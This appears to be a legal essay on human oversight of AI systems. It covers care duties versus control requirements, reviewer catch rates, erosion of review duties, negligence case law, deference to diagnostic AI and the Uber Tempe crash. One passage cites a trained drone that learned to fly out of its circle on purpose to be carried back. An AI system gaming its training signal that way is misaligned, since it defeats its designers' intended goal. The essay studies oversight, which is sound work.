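# Duties of Care and Requirements of Control in the Law of Human Oversight of AI

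## Duties of care and requirements of control

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which someone monitors what a system does and intervenes to reduce the risk of harm. Legislatures, courts and diplomats ask for it in settings as different as welfare offices and battlefields. A law can either require people to act carefully around the system or require a particular arrangement, such as a person who must sign off or a switch that stops the system.

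A British benefits system shows how much these differ. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can request an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to assess these requests for fraud risk. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, an employee reviews the available information on each high-risk request and decides whether to approve it. The department provided 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion.

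If Parliament wanted to write a duty of oversight for this process, one draft might read, "The official shall take reasonable care in relying on the system." Another might read, "No refusal takes effect until a trained official has reviewed the file and recorded reasons."

The draft about reasonable care sets a care standard, a legal duty to behave in a certain way, usually as a reasonable person or organisation would in the circumstances. The draft about reviewed files sets a control requirement, a legal duty to have a particular arrangement in place, such as a human approver, an operating limit, a log or a means of shutdown.

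An official can breach either the duty of care or the control requirement while meeting the other. Suppose an official spends half an hour on a file, calls the claimant and refuses the advance for good reasons, but forgets to write them down. The official took care, but the refusal has no effect under the control requirement. A colleague who spends twenty seconds on each file and types "information inconsistent" has plainly not taken reasonable care, but has arguably satisfied the control requirement. A court might disagree and hold that twenty seconds is not a review. It would then be reading a small standard of care into the word "reviewed", and most control requirements that depend on a person contain a similar word.

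The two obligations also fall on different people. The duty of reasonable care falls mainly on the official handling the case, even if the employer ends up paying. The control requirement falls on whoever builds the process, since the software has to hold back a refusal until someone has filled in the reasons. A missing approver is a breach from the first day, even if no claimant has been harmed, whereas carelessness seldom reaches a court until someone has been harmed.

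### Rules and standards

The difference between duties of care and requirements of control is separate from the difference between vague and precise obligations, which legal theory describes with the terms "standard" and "rule." A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what people must do, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves that to judgment in the circumstances. The phrase "care standard" can be slightly confusing here, because a care standard can take the form of a rule.

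| | Rule: content fixed in advance | Standard: content judged in the circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| **Care standard** | Before relying on the system, the official works through a mandatory checklist: identity, address, bank details, earlier claims | "The official shall take reasonable care in relying on the system" |
| **Control requirement** | "No refusal takes effect until a trained official has reviewed the file and recorded reasons" | "Meaningful human control" |

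The demand for "meaningful human control", which comes from diplomacy over autonomous weapons, does not specify what arrangement would satisfy it. New York enacted an equally open requirement for public benefits. The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023), which the governor signed at the end of 2024, barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Its definition required reviewers to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained in its use and have the authority to approve, deny or modify a decision. It did not set a caseload, a minimum time per file or a share of files that a person must read.

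*Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), makes the economic case for choosing one form over the other by comparing who bears the costs of each and when. Rules usually cost more to create because the lawmaker has to work out the right conduct beforehand and write it down. Standards cost more to use because each person has to interpret the standard before acting, and a court has to interpret it again if a dispute follows. The lawmaker bears the cost of creation once, while people and courts bear the cost of use every time, so the case for a rule is stronger the more often a kind of conduct occurs and the more alike the occurrences are.

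Suppose the rule costs *R* to create and *r* to apply to each decision, while the standard costs *S* to create and *s* to apply. Over *n* decisions, the rule is cheaper overall when *R* + *rn* < *S* + *sn*, which means when *n* > (*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*). If a rule cost £2 million more to write than a standard and saved £5 on each decision (both figures are invented), it would recover its extra cost after 400,000 decisions. A benefits agency can make that many decisions quickly, but a body that investigates rare accidents with unfamiliar machines may never do so.

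Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out how it applies to what they are about to do, so a rule tends to shape conduct better than a standard whose content a court settles years later. But a rule written for the typical case will catch some cases that it should let through and miss others that it should catch. Exceptions make a law more detailed, but detail doesn't make it a rule. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, again separates how detailed a law is from when its content is settled. For example, "No machine may refuse a claim" is a rule of six words, while a court that weighs a dozen factors after the event is applying a very detailed standard.

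The simple formula leaves out how fast AI systems change. A legislature that has written a rule around one model may have to incur *R* again for the next. But the argument concerns only the columns of the table, so it gives no reason to prefer care to control.

### Approvers and supervisors

Control requirements that call for a human overseer must specify what that person does. An approver must act before each decision takes effect, while a supervisor watches a running system and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the approver as a gate and the supervisor as a switch, because the process yields no decision without the approver but continues without the supervisor.

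Small changes in wording move a person from one role to the other. An official is an approver if a refusal goes out only when they click "confirm", and a supervisor if it goes out after 24 hours unless they object. The two arrangements look nearly identical on an ordinary day, but when the official is ill, no claimant is refused under the approval rule and every flagged claimant is refused under the veto rule. Baum and Laux point out that a standard engineering scale of automation places approval and timed veto next to each other, as if they differed only by degree.

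Supervisors also differ in when they can act. Someone at a live dashboard can stop a decision in progress. Someone who reads the logs on Friday can only change how the system treats next week's claimants, and someone who sets limits before the system starts never sees an individual decision.

Sources disagree on whether an approver or a supervisor protects people better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval of each decision as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and warns that it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Baum and Laux go further, arguing that a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than an approver who clicks without thinking. Their argument is conceptual and not backed by measurements, and they concede that supervision is also difficult because it demands steady attention from someone who has little to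 do. An approver with enough time for each file seems likely to protect people at least as well as a supervisor, but providing that time is expensive.

Both roles are open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation, or may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Idleness is part of the cause, but users of a system that is right nineteen times in twenty also learn that checking rarely finds an error, and they start their reasoning from the score on the screen. The effect can be large. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment with 40 clinicians in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

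DWP has tried to prevent this bias through the design of its reviews. It does not show reviewers the risk rating or tell them that the model referred the case. It also mixes in randomly sampled control cases, so receiving a case is not by itself a reason for suspicion. This works because benefits officials can judge a file without the model's help. The surgeons in one of Baum and Laux's examples need an AI overlay to see tissue boundaries, so they could not form the same judgment if it were withheld.

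### Three tests of a duty

However a legislature words the duty, it is effective only if the people bound by it can put it into practice, outsiders can check that they have, and they keep following it despite time pressure, cost and habit.

A duty is operationalizable if those who must comply can turn it into instructions, designs and staffing before anything goes wrong. The evidence is the manuals, screen designs, rosters and training courses they produced beforehand. It also helps to ask whether two agencies reading the same text separately would build roughly the same thing. A programmer can make the software withhold a refusal until an official has entered reasons, but the author of a manual on "reasonable care" has to guess what a judge will consider reasonable.

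Outside guidance can narrow that guess. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight, based on a framework that divides oversight into a task, the people assigned to it, the technology they use and the organisation around them. But nobody can yet supply the threshold for sufficient oversight. Baum and Laux note that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", so an agency can complete the template and still not know whether its oversight suffices.

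A duty is auditable if an outsider can check compliance from records or tests, without waiting for harm. DWP is fairly open, but its record allows only a partial check. DWP states that a human always decides on flagged requests, and it explains its precautions against bias. It withholds the scale of the model's use under an exemption in freedom of information law. The entry for required training reads "N/A", and the record gives no figures for how long reviewers spend on a file or how often they decline. DWP also writes that a human makes all payment decisions, yet it compares payment delays with those for requests "approved automatically". Perhaps people decide only the referred cases, but a reader cannot be sure from the record.

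Some of this secrecy is justified, since fraudsters would benefit from knowing how the model works. But it also means that outsiders can learn that an approver exists, though not whether the approver exercises judgment. The only performance figure is DWP's report that the model is about three times as effective as a random sample at finding fraud risk. DWP measures this by the reviewers' own decisions, so the figure cannot show whether those decisions are right. Better evidence would include time stamps, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, and the results of a seeded-error test. In such a test, an auditor inserts known errors into a reviewer's work and counts how many the reviewer catches.

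The last test is whether a duty resists erosion, which is the loss of its practical force while its wording stays the same, or the weakening of the wording itself. This test requires evidence from at least two dates, such as files per reviewer, minutes per file, rates of rejection and successive versions of the legal text. A falling rate of rejection is ambiguous on its own, because the reviewers may have stopped looking or the model may have improved. Repeating a test with seeded errors each year would distinguish between these explanations.

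### Four routes of erosion

The simplest way to weaken human review is to increase the reviewer's workload. An official with seven hours for 100 files has just over four minutes for each. If the agency doubles the caseload, the official has about two, although the statute's requirement that each file be "reviewed" is unchanged. A manager who sets a target for clearing the backlog weakens the safeguard even if no one decided to weaken it.

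Habit affects reviewers more slowly, and can do so even when they have plenty of time. Part of the effect is automation bias, which grows stronger with repetition. Baum and Laux describe a subtler version, in which a clinician oversees an intensive care warning system. Over months of use, the clinician adopts the system's way of assessing risk and relies on it even when overriding an alert. The clinician still supervises the system, but without independent judgment.

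Changing professional custom mainly threatens care standards, because what counts as reasonable depends partly on what others in the field do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces this in Australian law, where the test of peer professional opinion shifts as a profession adopts a tool. Company directors face a similar test, based on what a reasonable director would have detected with the information systems available. In the enforcement cases against the bank Westpac and the casino company Crown, the lack of adequate automated systems was itself the contravention.

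If software catches more money laundering than clerks do, a duty to use it raises the standard of care. The standard erodes when relying on the tool is enough to meet it, so that a professional who once had to check the answer now has only to show that everybody uses the same product.

The remaining route is to amend or postpone the text, and New York has done so twice. The human-review requirement in the LOADinG Act was due to apply one year after the act became law, but it never took effect. A bill that the New York State Senate (2025) printed that January removed the requirement and its definition, and repealed the accompanying impact assessments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 14 February 2025, according to *New York LOADinG Act Amended* in the legal newsletter Byte Back. The amended act instead requires agencies to publish a list of the automated tools they use in employment decisions,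 alongside a statewide inventory of AI systems.

Later that year, a new text from the New York State Senate (2025) restored the definition of meaningful human review and extended its reach to cities, counties and school districts, but mentioned the review only within a duty to carry out impact assessments. A bill from the New York State Senate (2026) then repealed the whole article, again before it was due to apply. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, dates the signature to 13 February 2026. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will promptly amend it, so the review clauses may have had little prospect of binding anyone. The lists of employment tools survived both rounds of changes. They are inexpensive to produce and easy to audit, and they do not require a person to review decisions about claimants.

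The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. For systems used in fields such as employment and credit assessment, that duty was to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation came into force six days before the deadline and, as the National Law Review reported, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027. The wording of the duty did not change. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that, until then, contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does.

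## Negligence law: from railway crossings to AI supervisors

Negligence is the broadest care standard in the common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries. It covers people who supervise machines even where no legislation mentions machines. A person who sues must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury. They must show that each of these elements is more likely than not. American lawyers often divide causation into factual and proximate cause, as Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, does in its account of AI liability. The breach must be both a factual cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it, and a proximate cause, meaning that the connection is close enough to justify holding the defendant responsible.

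For someone who oversees a machine, breach is the hardest element to predict.

### The man of ordinary prudence

The classic test for breach comes from the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land. The state of the hay raised concerns about fire, and people warned him repeatedly over five weeks. His stock was insured, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He made a chimney through the hay instead, which may have made matters worse. The stack ignited by itself, and the fire spread through his barn and stables to two cottages belonging to Vaughan.

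Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have asked only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and that he should not be liable for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". The lawyer also complained that "ordinary prudence" was too uncertain a standard. Chief Justice Tindal thought that basing liability on each person's own judgment would be far more uncertain, "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", whereas juries had always been able to decide what a prudent man would have done.

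The law therefore makes no allowance for an overseer of AI who is tired, slow or badly trained. Extra knowledge, however, counts against a defendant. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) notes that English courts judge people who know more than the ordinary person in the light of what they know. A company whose logs show that its reviewers miss most errors could hardly claim that it trusted those reviewers.

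"Ordinary prudence" doesn't translate into a number of files per hour, and judges have sometimes tried to supply something firmer.

### Get out and look

A train going at least 60 miles an hour killed Nathan Goodman as he drove a truck over a railway crossing in daylight. A railway building had blocked his view. His widow's lawyers said he could not see past it until he was about 20 feet from the first rail, by which time he had slowed to five or six miles an hour. At six miles an hour, the truck would have covered those 20 feet in a little over two seconds, while the train travelled 200 feet.

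A jury found for the widow, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the verdict in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is near "must stop and get out of his vehicle", though he thought drivers would seldom need to. He accepted that juries usually decide what due care means, but he believed that a clear standard should be "laid down once for all by the Courts".

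Holmes had written a standard of care in the form of a rule. It was easy to put into practice, since a haulage firm could have printed it on a card for its drivers. Less than seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether drivers should have to follow it.

John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, came to a crossing with four tracks, where box cars on the nearest track hid the main line. He stopped, looked and listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on. A passenger train hit him at 25 to 30 miles an hour. The lower courts applied Holmes's rule and held Pokora negligent without letting a jury consider the question.

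Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the Supreme Court, considered what would have happened if Pokora had obeyed. A train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so a driver who walks forward, sees an empty track, walks back and starts the engine may meet a train that was out of sight when he looked. Pokora also had nowhere good to leave the truck. If he left it on the first track, a locomotive might have pushed the box cars into it. At the kerb, it would have been so far away that whatever he saw would have been out of date by the time he walked back. He might have been safer driving on with all his senses alert.

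Cardozo concluded that judges should be cautious about turning standards of behaviour into rules of law, especially where there is "no background of experience" to draw on. He agreed that Goodman had been careless, because he believed the train had been plainly visible to Goodman for 18 feet. But he limited the rule about getting out of the vehicle and sent Pokora's case to a jury.

Holmes's rule failed because obeying it could put a driver in more danger, whereas the human-review clauses in New York failed because legislators repealed them before anyone had to comply. A law on automated trading could repeat Holmes's mistake if it made an operator pause the system and inspect its positions before every order. Prices would have moved by the time the operator released the order.

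The railway in Pokora's case also had a duty, which was a control requirement. An Illinois statute required railway companies to fit every locomotive with a steam whistle and a bell weighing at least 30 pounds. The crew had to sound one of them from at least 80 rods (a quarter of a mile) before a road crossing until the train reached it. At 30 miles an hour, that gives a driver half a minute's warning. Cardozo thought Pokora was entitled to take some assurance from hearing no bell or whistle.

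### A person aboard the barge

*Goodman* and *Pokora* concerned what a person must do at a dangerous spot. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered whether a person had to be there at all.

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges moored outside her. A tug arrived to move a barge from the next pier. A deckhand and a harbourmaster went aboard the moored barges, adjusted the ropes and left satisfied. Soon afterwards all six barges broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her bargee, the owner's attendant, had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose and later made up a story to explain his absence.

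Judge Learned Hand did not blame the breakaway on the bargee's absence, because the deckhand and the harbourmaster would have ignored any protest the bargee made. But a bargee on board would have found the hole and called the tugs. Hand therefore let the owner recover all of the collision damage but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking. In the terms now used for AI oversight, the bargee would have helped as a supervisor but not as an approver.

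Hand then reviewed a century of decisions on absent bargees and found no general rule. One judge had held the owners of an empty schooner liable when she broke loose in a gale, although local custom was to leave ships unattended. In another case, the court had found fault with a bargee who went ashore for breakfast when dockworkers were likely to cast off his lines. Other courts had excused bargees who were away overnight. Hand explained the different outcomes by saying that the owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if *B* < *PL*.

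*P* was high because crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry through a crowded wartime harbour. The burden included the bargee's confinement, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Hand held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard "during the working hours of daylight", unless the bargee had an excuse. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night and suggested that custom might settle it.

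A barge owner could draw up a roster from that holding, and an inspector could check compliance by walking along the pier at noon. But no owner could have worked out the required hours beforehand from the words "reasonable care", and those hours applied to one harbour in unusual conditions. A bargee's presence also does not guarantee his attention, since in one of the earlier cases that Hand discussed, the bargee had been asleep on board.

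### What a reviewer is worth

Precautions seldom remove a risk entirely, so the burden of a precaution should be compared with the expected loss it prevents. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of harmful actions, Hand's test requires the review when *B* < *cPL*, where *B* is the burden of the review, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

A hypothetical company's AI agent moves money for customers. Without review, one action in 2,000 would cost a customer $60,000, an expected loss of $30 per action. Human review costs $2 per action. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions prevents $24 of expected loss per action, so the company is negligent if it does without one. If the reviewer catches only 5 per cent, review prevents $1.50, which is less than it costs, and the company may drop it. The break-even catch rate is just under 7 per cent.

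Uncomfortably, the duty to employ reviewers disappears if they stop paying attention, although the agent is as dangerous as before. Over a million actions, 500 would be harmful. Attentive reviewers would stop 400 of them and inattentive reviewers 25, and the test would excuse the company from paying for the inattentive ones.

A court could follow *Vaughan* and ask what a reasonably careful reviewer would catch, so that a company could not lower its duty by tolerating careless staff. This test works if the reviewers are lazy, but not if nobody could stay alert while doing the job.

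The court could also apply Hand's test to improvements in the review. Suppose that another $3 per action would pay for shorter shifts and regular seeded-error tests, and that these raised the catch rate from 5 to 60 per cent. The extra $3 would prevent a further $16.50 of expected loss per action. The company could lawfully scrap its poor review only if it replaced it with the better one.

If no affordable review works, the test still applies to other precautions. A cap that reduced the largest possible loss from $60,000 to $6,000 would cut the expected loss from $30 to $3 per action. The company would have to adopt the cap unless it cost at least $27 per action in lost business and inconvenience. Taking care would then mean installing an operating limit, which a control requirement would have prescribed directly.

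Better machines also weaken the case for review. If only one action in 30,000 were harmful, the expected loss per action would be $2, and even a perfect reviewer would only break even. A reviewer who wrongly blocks one good payment in 100, at a cost of $50 each time, adds 50 cents to the burden. A more reliable system also tends to make its reviewers less attentive.

The calculation works only if somebody knows the numbers. Berz objects that it cannot be done when a system is too opaque for anyone to estimate its risk in the individual case. The catch rate can at least be measured, but negligence law does not oblige a company to measure it before anyone is hurt. English courts do not use Hand's formula as a legal test, though they weigh much the same factors.

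### Custom and new devices

Without such figures, courts often look at what others in the same trade do. Hand had explained the limits of that approach 15 years earlier, in the Second Circuit's *The TJ Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges up the American east coast each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Four other tugs on the same route had picked up the forecast and taken shelter behind the Delaware breakwater, according to a case summary by LexPlug, a study site for law students.

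The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked receivers, and the Second Circuit agreed. Tug owners had no general custom of carrying receivers, but Hand wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of prudence and never the measure of it, since a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Some tugs had receivers, and Hand thought their owners were right and the others too slack.

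American courts were slower to apply this reasoning to doctors, as Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) recount in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*. For much of the twentieth century, a doctor could usually defeat a negligence claim by showing that other doctors did the same, and courts sometimes counted only doctors in the same kind of town. In an early exception in 1974, the Supreme Court of Washington held that ophthalmologists should have given a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people of that age. By 2009, almost half the states had replaced medical custom with a standard of reasonable care.

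The standard of care can change quickly once a device is shown to work. Automated defibrillators became the standard of care for American first responders in 1988, only a decade after the first articles on their clinical use. The standard can also change on poor evidence. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that prediction, but Froomkin and colleagues report that malpractice verdicts continued.

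### When care requires deference

The new device in *The T.J. Hooper* gave the captain better information but left the decision to him, whereas a diagnostic AI offers the decision itself. Froomkin and colleagues argue that once such systems are demonstrably better than doctors, malpractice law will require hospitals to use them and then discourage doctors from disagreeing with them.

The argument starts from how easy AI diagnosis is to adopt. A hospital can buy it as an online service, without the expensive equipment or surgical retraining that slowed earlier inventions, so it would have little excuse for not using a better system. If a diagnosis was wrong, a doctor who had followed the machine could cite the professional standard, while one who had overruled it would have to explain why. Insurers would notice the difference. Doctors would still have to reject a plainly absurd answer, but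 few would risk overruling a plausible one.

Froomkin and colleagues expected such superiority to arrive "someday". Berz notes that by 2025 Microsoft's diagnostic system had reached up to 85 per cent accuracy on case studies where experienced physicians scored less than a quarter of that. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* in which the system and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that the system was right on 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. The physicians were not specialists and the patients were simulated, so a hospital could not assume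 the same gap on its wards, but a claimant's lawyer would certainly quote the figures.

On these figures, overruling the system looks reckless. If we assume for simplicity that the system and the physician make their mistakes independently, then on the hard cases the system would be right and the physician wrong 53 per cent of the time, and the physician would be right and the system wrong 6 per cent of the time. A physician who prevailed in every disagreement would do great harm, but one who never objected would let the system's errors stand in that 6 per cent of cases. The value of human review lies in identifying those cases.

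Froomkin and colleagues worry more about the effects of years of deference to machines than about the individual patient. Hospitals would train fewer specialists, and future systems would learn from records made up mostly of machine decisions. If a system consistently misread a set of symptoms and doctors acted on its answers, there would be no contrary data to reveal the error.

They consider excusing doctors who overrule a machine unless they are grossly negligent, but fear this would lead to too many bad overrides. They prefer to fix the standard of care as a machine plus meaningful review by a physician. They admit that "meaningful" is vague and hope that litigation will define it. They also accept that keeping physicians involved costs money and could put care out of some patients' reach. Their proposal places a control requirement inside a care standard to stop it from eroding. Hand's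 test, applied to one patient at a time, might never justify that requirement, because much of the benefit goes to future patients.

A short reply published by Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, questions whether doctors could leave the process at all. Diagnosis means assigning patients to categories that people have defined, and doctors judge afterwards whether the assignment was correct. This is a fair point about false alarms, since a surgeon who operates and finds no tumour learns of the mistake at once. But a missed cancer may take far longer to discover, as Froomkin and colleagues observe.

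Berz gives a fuller answer from English law, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the practice and that opinion withstands logical analysis. Berz argues that a machine's better average performance creates no duty to use it or follow it. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient, and its errors may fall mainly on people whom the training data represents poorly. Good scores in development can also mislead. Berz cites a study in which models used to predict patients' decline failed to detect up to two thirds of critical injuries.

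Berz argues that a duty to use a system arises only when regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge its limits. A duty to follow a particular recommendation also requires an explanation that the doctor can question in clinical terms. Once these conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the recommendation needs a reason based on evidence, and "mere unease" is not enough.

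This does more to change what triggers the pressure to defer than to remove it. An official endorsement is easier to find and audit than a shift in professional opinion, and it gives hospitals notice. But once NICE has endorsed a system that explains itself, a doctor who disagrees with it must again justify the decision. The demand for explanations would protect a doctor's independence from opaque systems, but if such a system kept anything like Microsoft's margin in real hospitals, that independence would lead to missed diagnoses.

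### Errors that a user cannot foresee

Nobody is negligent for failing to prevent harm that a reasonable person could not have foreseen. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) argues that AI strains this principle even when a human makes the final decision.

When a doctor relies on a faulty diagnostic tool, it is easy to foresee that a patient may be misdiagnosed. That satisfies the usual legal tests, which do not require anyone to predict exactly how the error will come about. But the doctor cannot tell which of the tool's answers is wrong. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that one expert took for a mistake, and it turned out to be excellent. A person supervising a tool that detects patterns beyond human reach has the same difficulty every day in telling mistakes from good answers.

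Some AI errors remain obvious. Selbst borrows the example of a drone that researchers trained to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back to the middle, so it learned to leave the circle on purpose. A human operator told to "fly out" would have ignored the instruction, and would deserve blame for obeying it. Selbst thinks courts can only hold users liable for all the errors that nobody can recognise, which is strict liability (liability without fault), or for none of them. He expects courts to avoid strict liability and leave the injured without compensation.

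Limited human attention creates a second problem. Systems that warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations often raise so many alarms that doctors ignore them or turn them off, and the software records this. Courts face the same difficulty in claims against drivers of partly automated cars. Requiring extraordinary vigilance would discourage people from using the technology, while requiring only what an average person can manage would leave more victims without compensation.

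Negligence law has always held people liable for some lapses they cannot entirely avoid, such as a moment's inattention at the wheel. Selbst calls these "pockets of strict liability" and thinks they are tolerable because they are exceptional. Requiring people to monitor a machine constantly could make such lapses routine. The objective standard of *Vaughan*, that of the prudent man, would then require a level of attention that hardly anyone can sustain.

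Courts normally solve such problems over time, as people learn what sensible use of a device looks like. Selbst doubts this will happen with AI, because companies keep their systems secret and change them quickly. Cardozo's "background of experience" may be out of date before a judge can use it.

Selbst wrote about tools with a single purpose and expected them to cause only familiar kinds of harm. AI agents that plan and use other software have made that assumption less reliable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, observes that harm may come about in a way that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. Yao would treat cases differently according to whether the person used the system purely as a tool, the person and the system planned jointly, or the system drifted off on its own.

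Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that a developer should not escape liability because the particular chain of events was new or obscure. Courts should use broad categories that favour claimants to decide whether a duty exists, and examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause. This approach deals well with a developer who says that nobody could have predicted the details, but it is less helpful in the case of a reviewer who knew that one output in a thousand would be wrong and could not tell which.

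### Negligence per se

Legislation can settle some of these questions before a case reaches court. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, a person who breaks a safety statute without excuse has breached the duty of care, and the jury need not decide whether the conduct was reasonable. The doctrine applies only if the claimant belongs to the group the legislature meant to protect and suffered the kind of harm it meant to prevent. Some states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence. Cardozo was wary of rules made by judges, but he accepted a statutory rule in the New York case *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), where he held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself.

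The doctrine makes a control requirement part of the standard of care. Suppose a state required a trained person to approve every transfer above $10,000 made by an AI agent, to protect customers from wrongful payments. A customer who lost $60,000 in a transfer that nobody approved could prove breach from the company's log, without experts debating how much supervision a reasonable company provides. German law offers a similar route. Berz notes that a claimant there can seek damages for breach of a protective statute, which may include duties under the EU's AI Act.

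The customer would still have to prove causation, and the catch rate matters again. If approvers stop 80 per cent of harmful transfers, an approver would probably have stopped this one. If they stop 5 per cent, the missing approval probably made no difference, and the customer loses. Courts dislike deciding causation on statistics alone, so neither result is certain, but a company with ineffective approvers would have a better defence on causation than a company with good ones.

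Missing records can help the claimant. Berz describes an English case from 2010 in which the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to take compulsory measurements of noise at work. In a case from 2012, the judge refused to draw a similar inference from a missing call log because the defendant had no duty to keep it. A legal duty to log what an AI system did and how its reviewer responded could therefore affect an ordinary negligence claim, even if the log has disappeared.

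Complying with a statute does not usually settle whether a defendant was negligent. In *Pokora*, Cardozo wrote that the bell and whistle "did not exhaust the defendant's duty" where the railway knew that obstructions on its land made a crossing especially dangerous. Similarly, a company whose approver clicked "confirm" on every transfer would have met the approval requirement, at least on paper, but a customer could still argue that a reasonable company would have noticed that the approver never rejected one.

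## Drivers who supervise automated cars

Supervising a car that usually drives itself is demanding because the car carries on unless the person intervenes, sometimes within a second or two. The law has dealt with this job in different ways. An Arizona court sentenced the person in the driver's seat, a Florida jury divided the fault between the driver and the manufacturer, and the British Parliament decided that the person should not have to watch.

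### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

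| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Laser sensors classify her as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, predicting that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
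| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. It had done little before then because its software discarded an object's earlier positions every time it changed the object's classification, so it kept treating her as a new object. The software's designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

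Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system relied on the operator to handle any emergency that called for hard braking, but did not alert the operator to this. If a crash had become unavoidable by the end of the second, the system slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other.

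Safety therefore depended entirely on Vasquez, who looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. One of those glances lasted 26.5 seconds. A television show streamed from her account throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

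The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a bend. Braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The agency named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez had begun training for the passenger seat and switched to working alone that October. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard.

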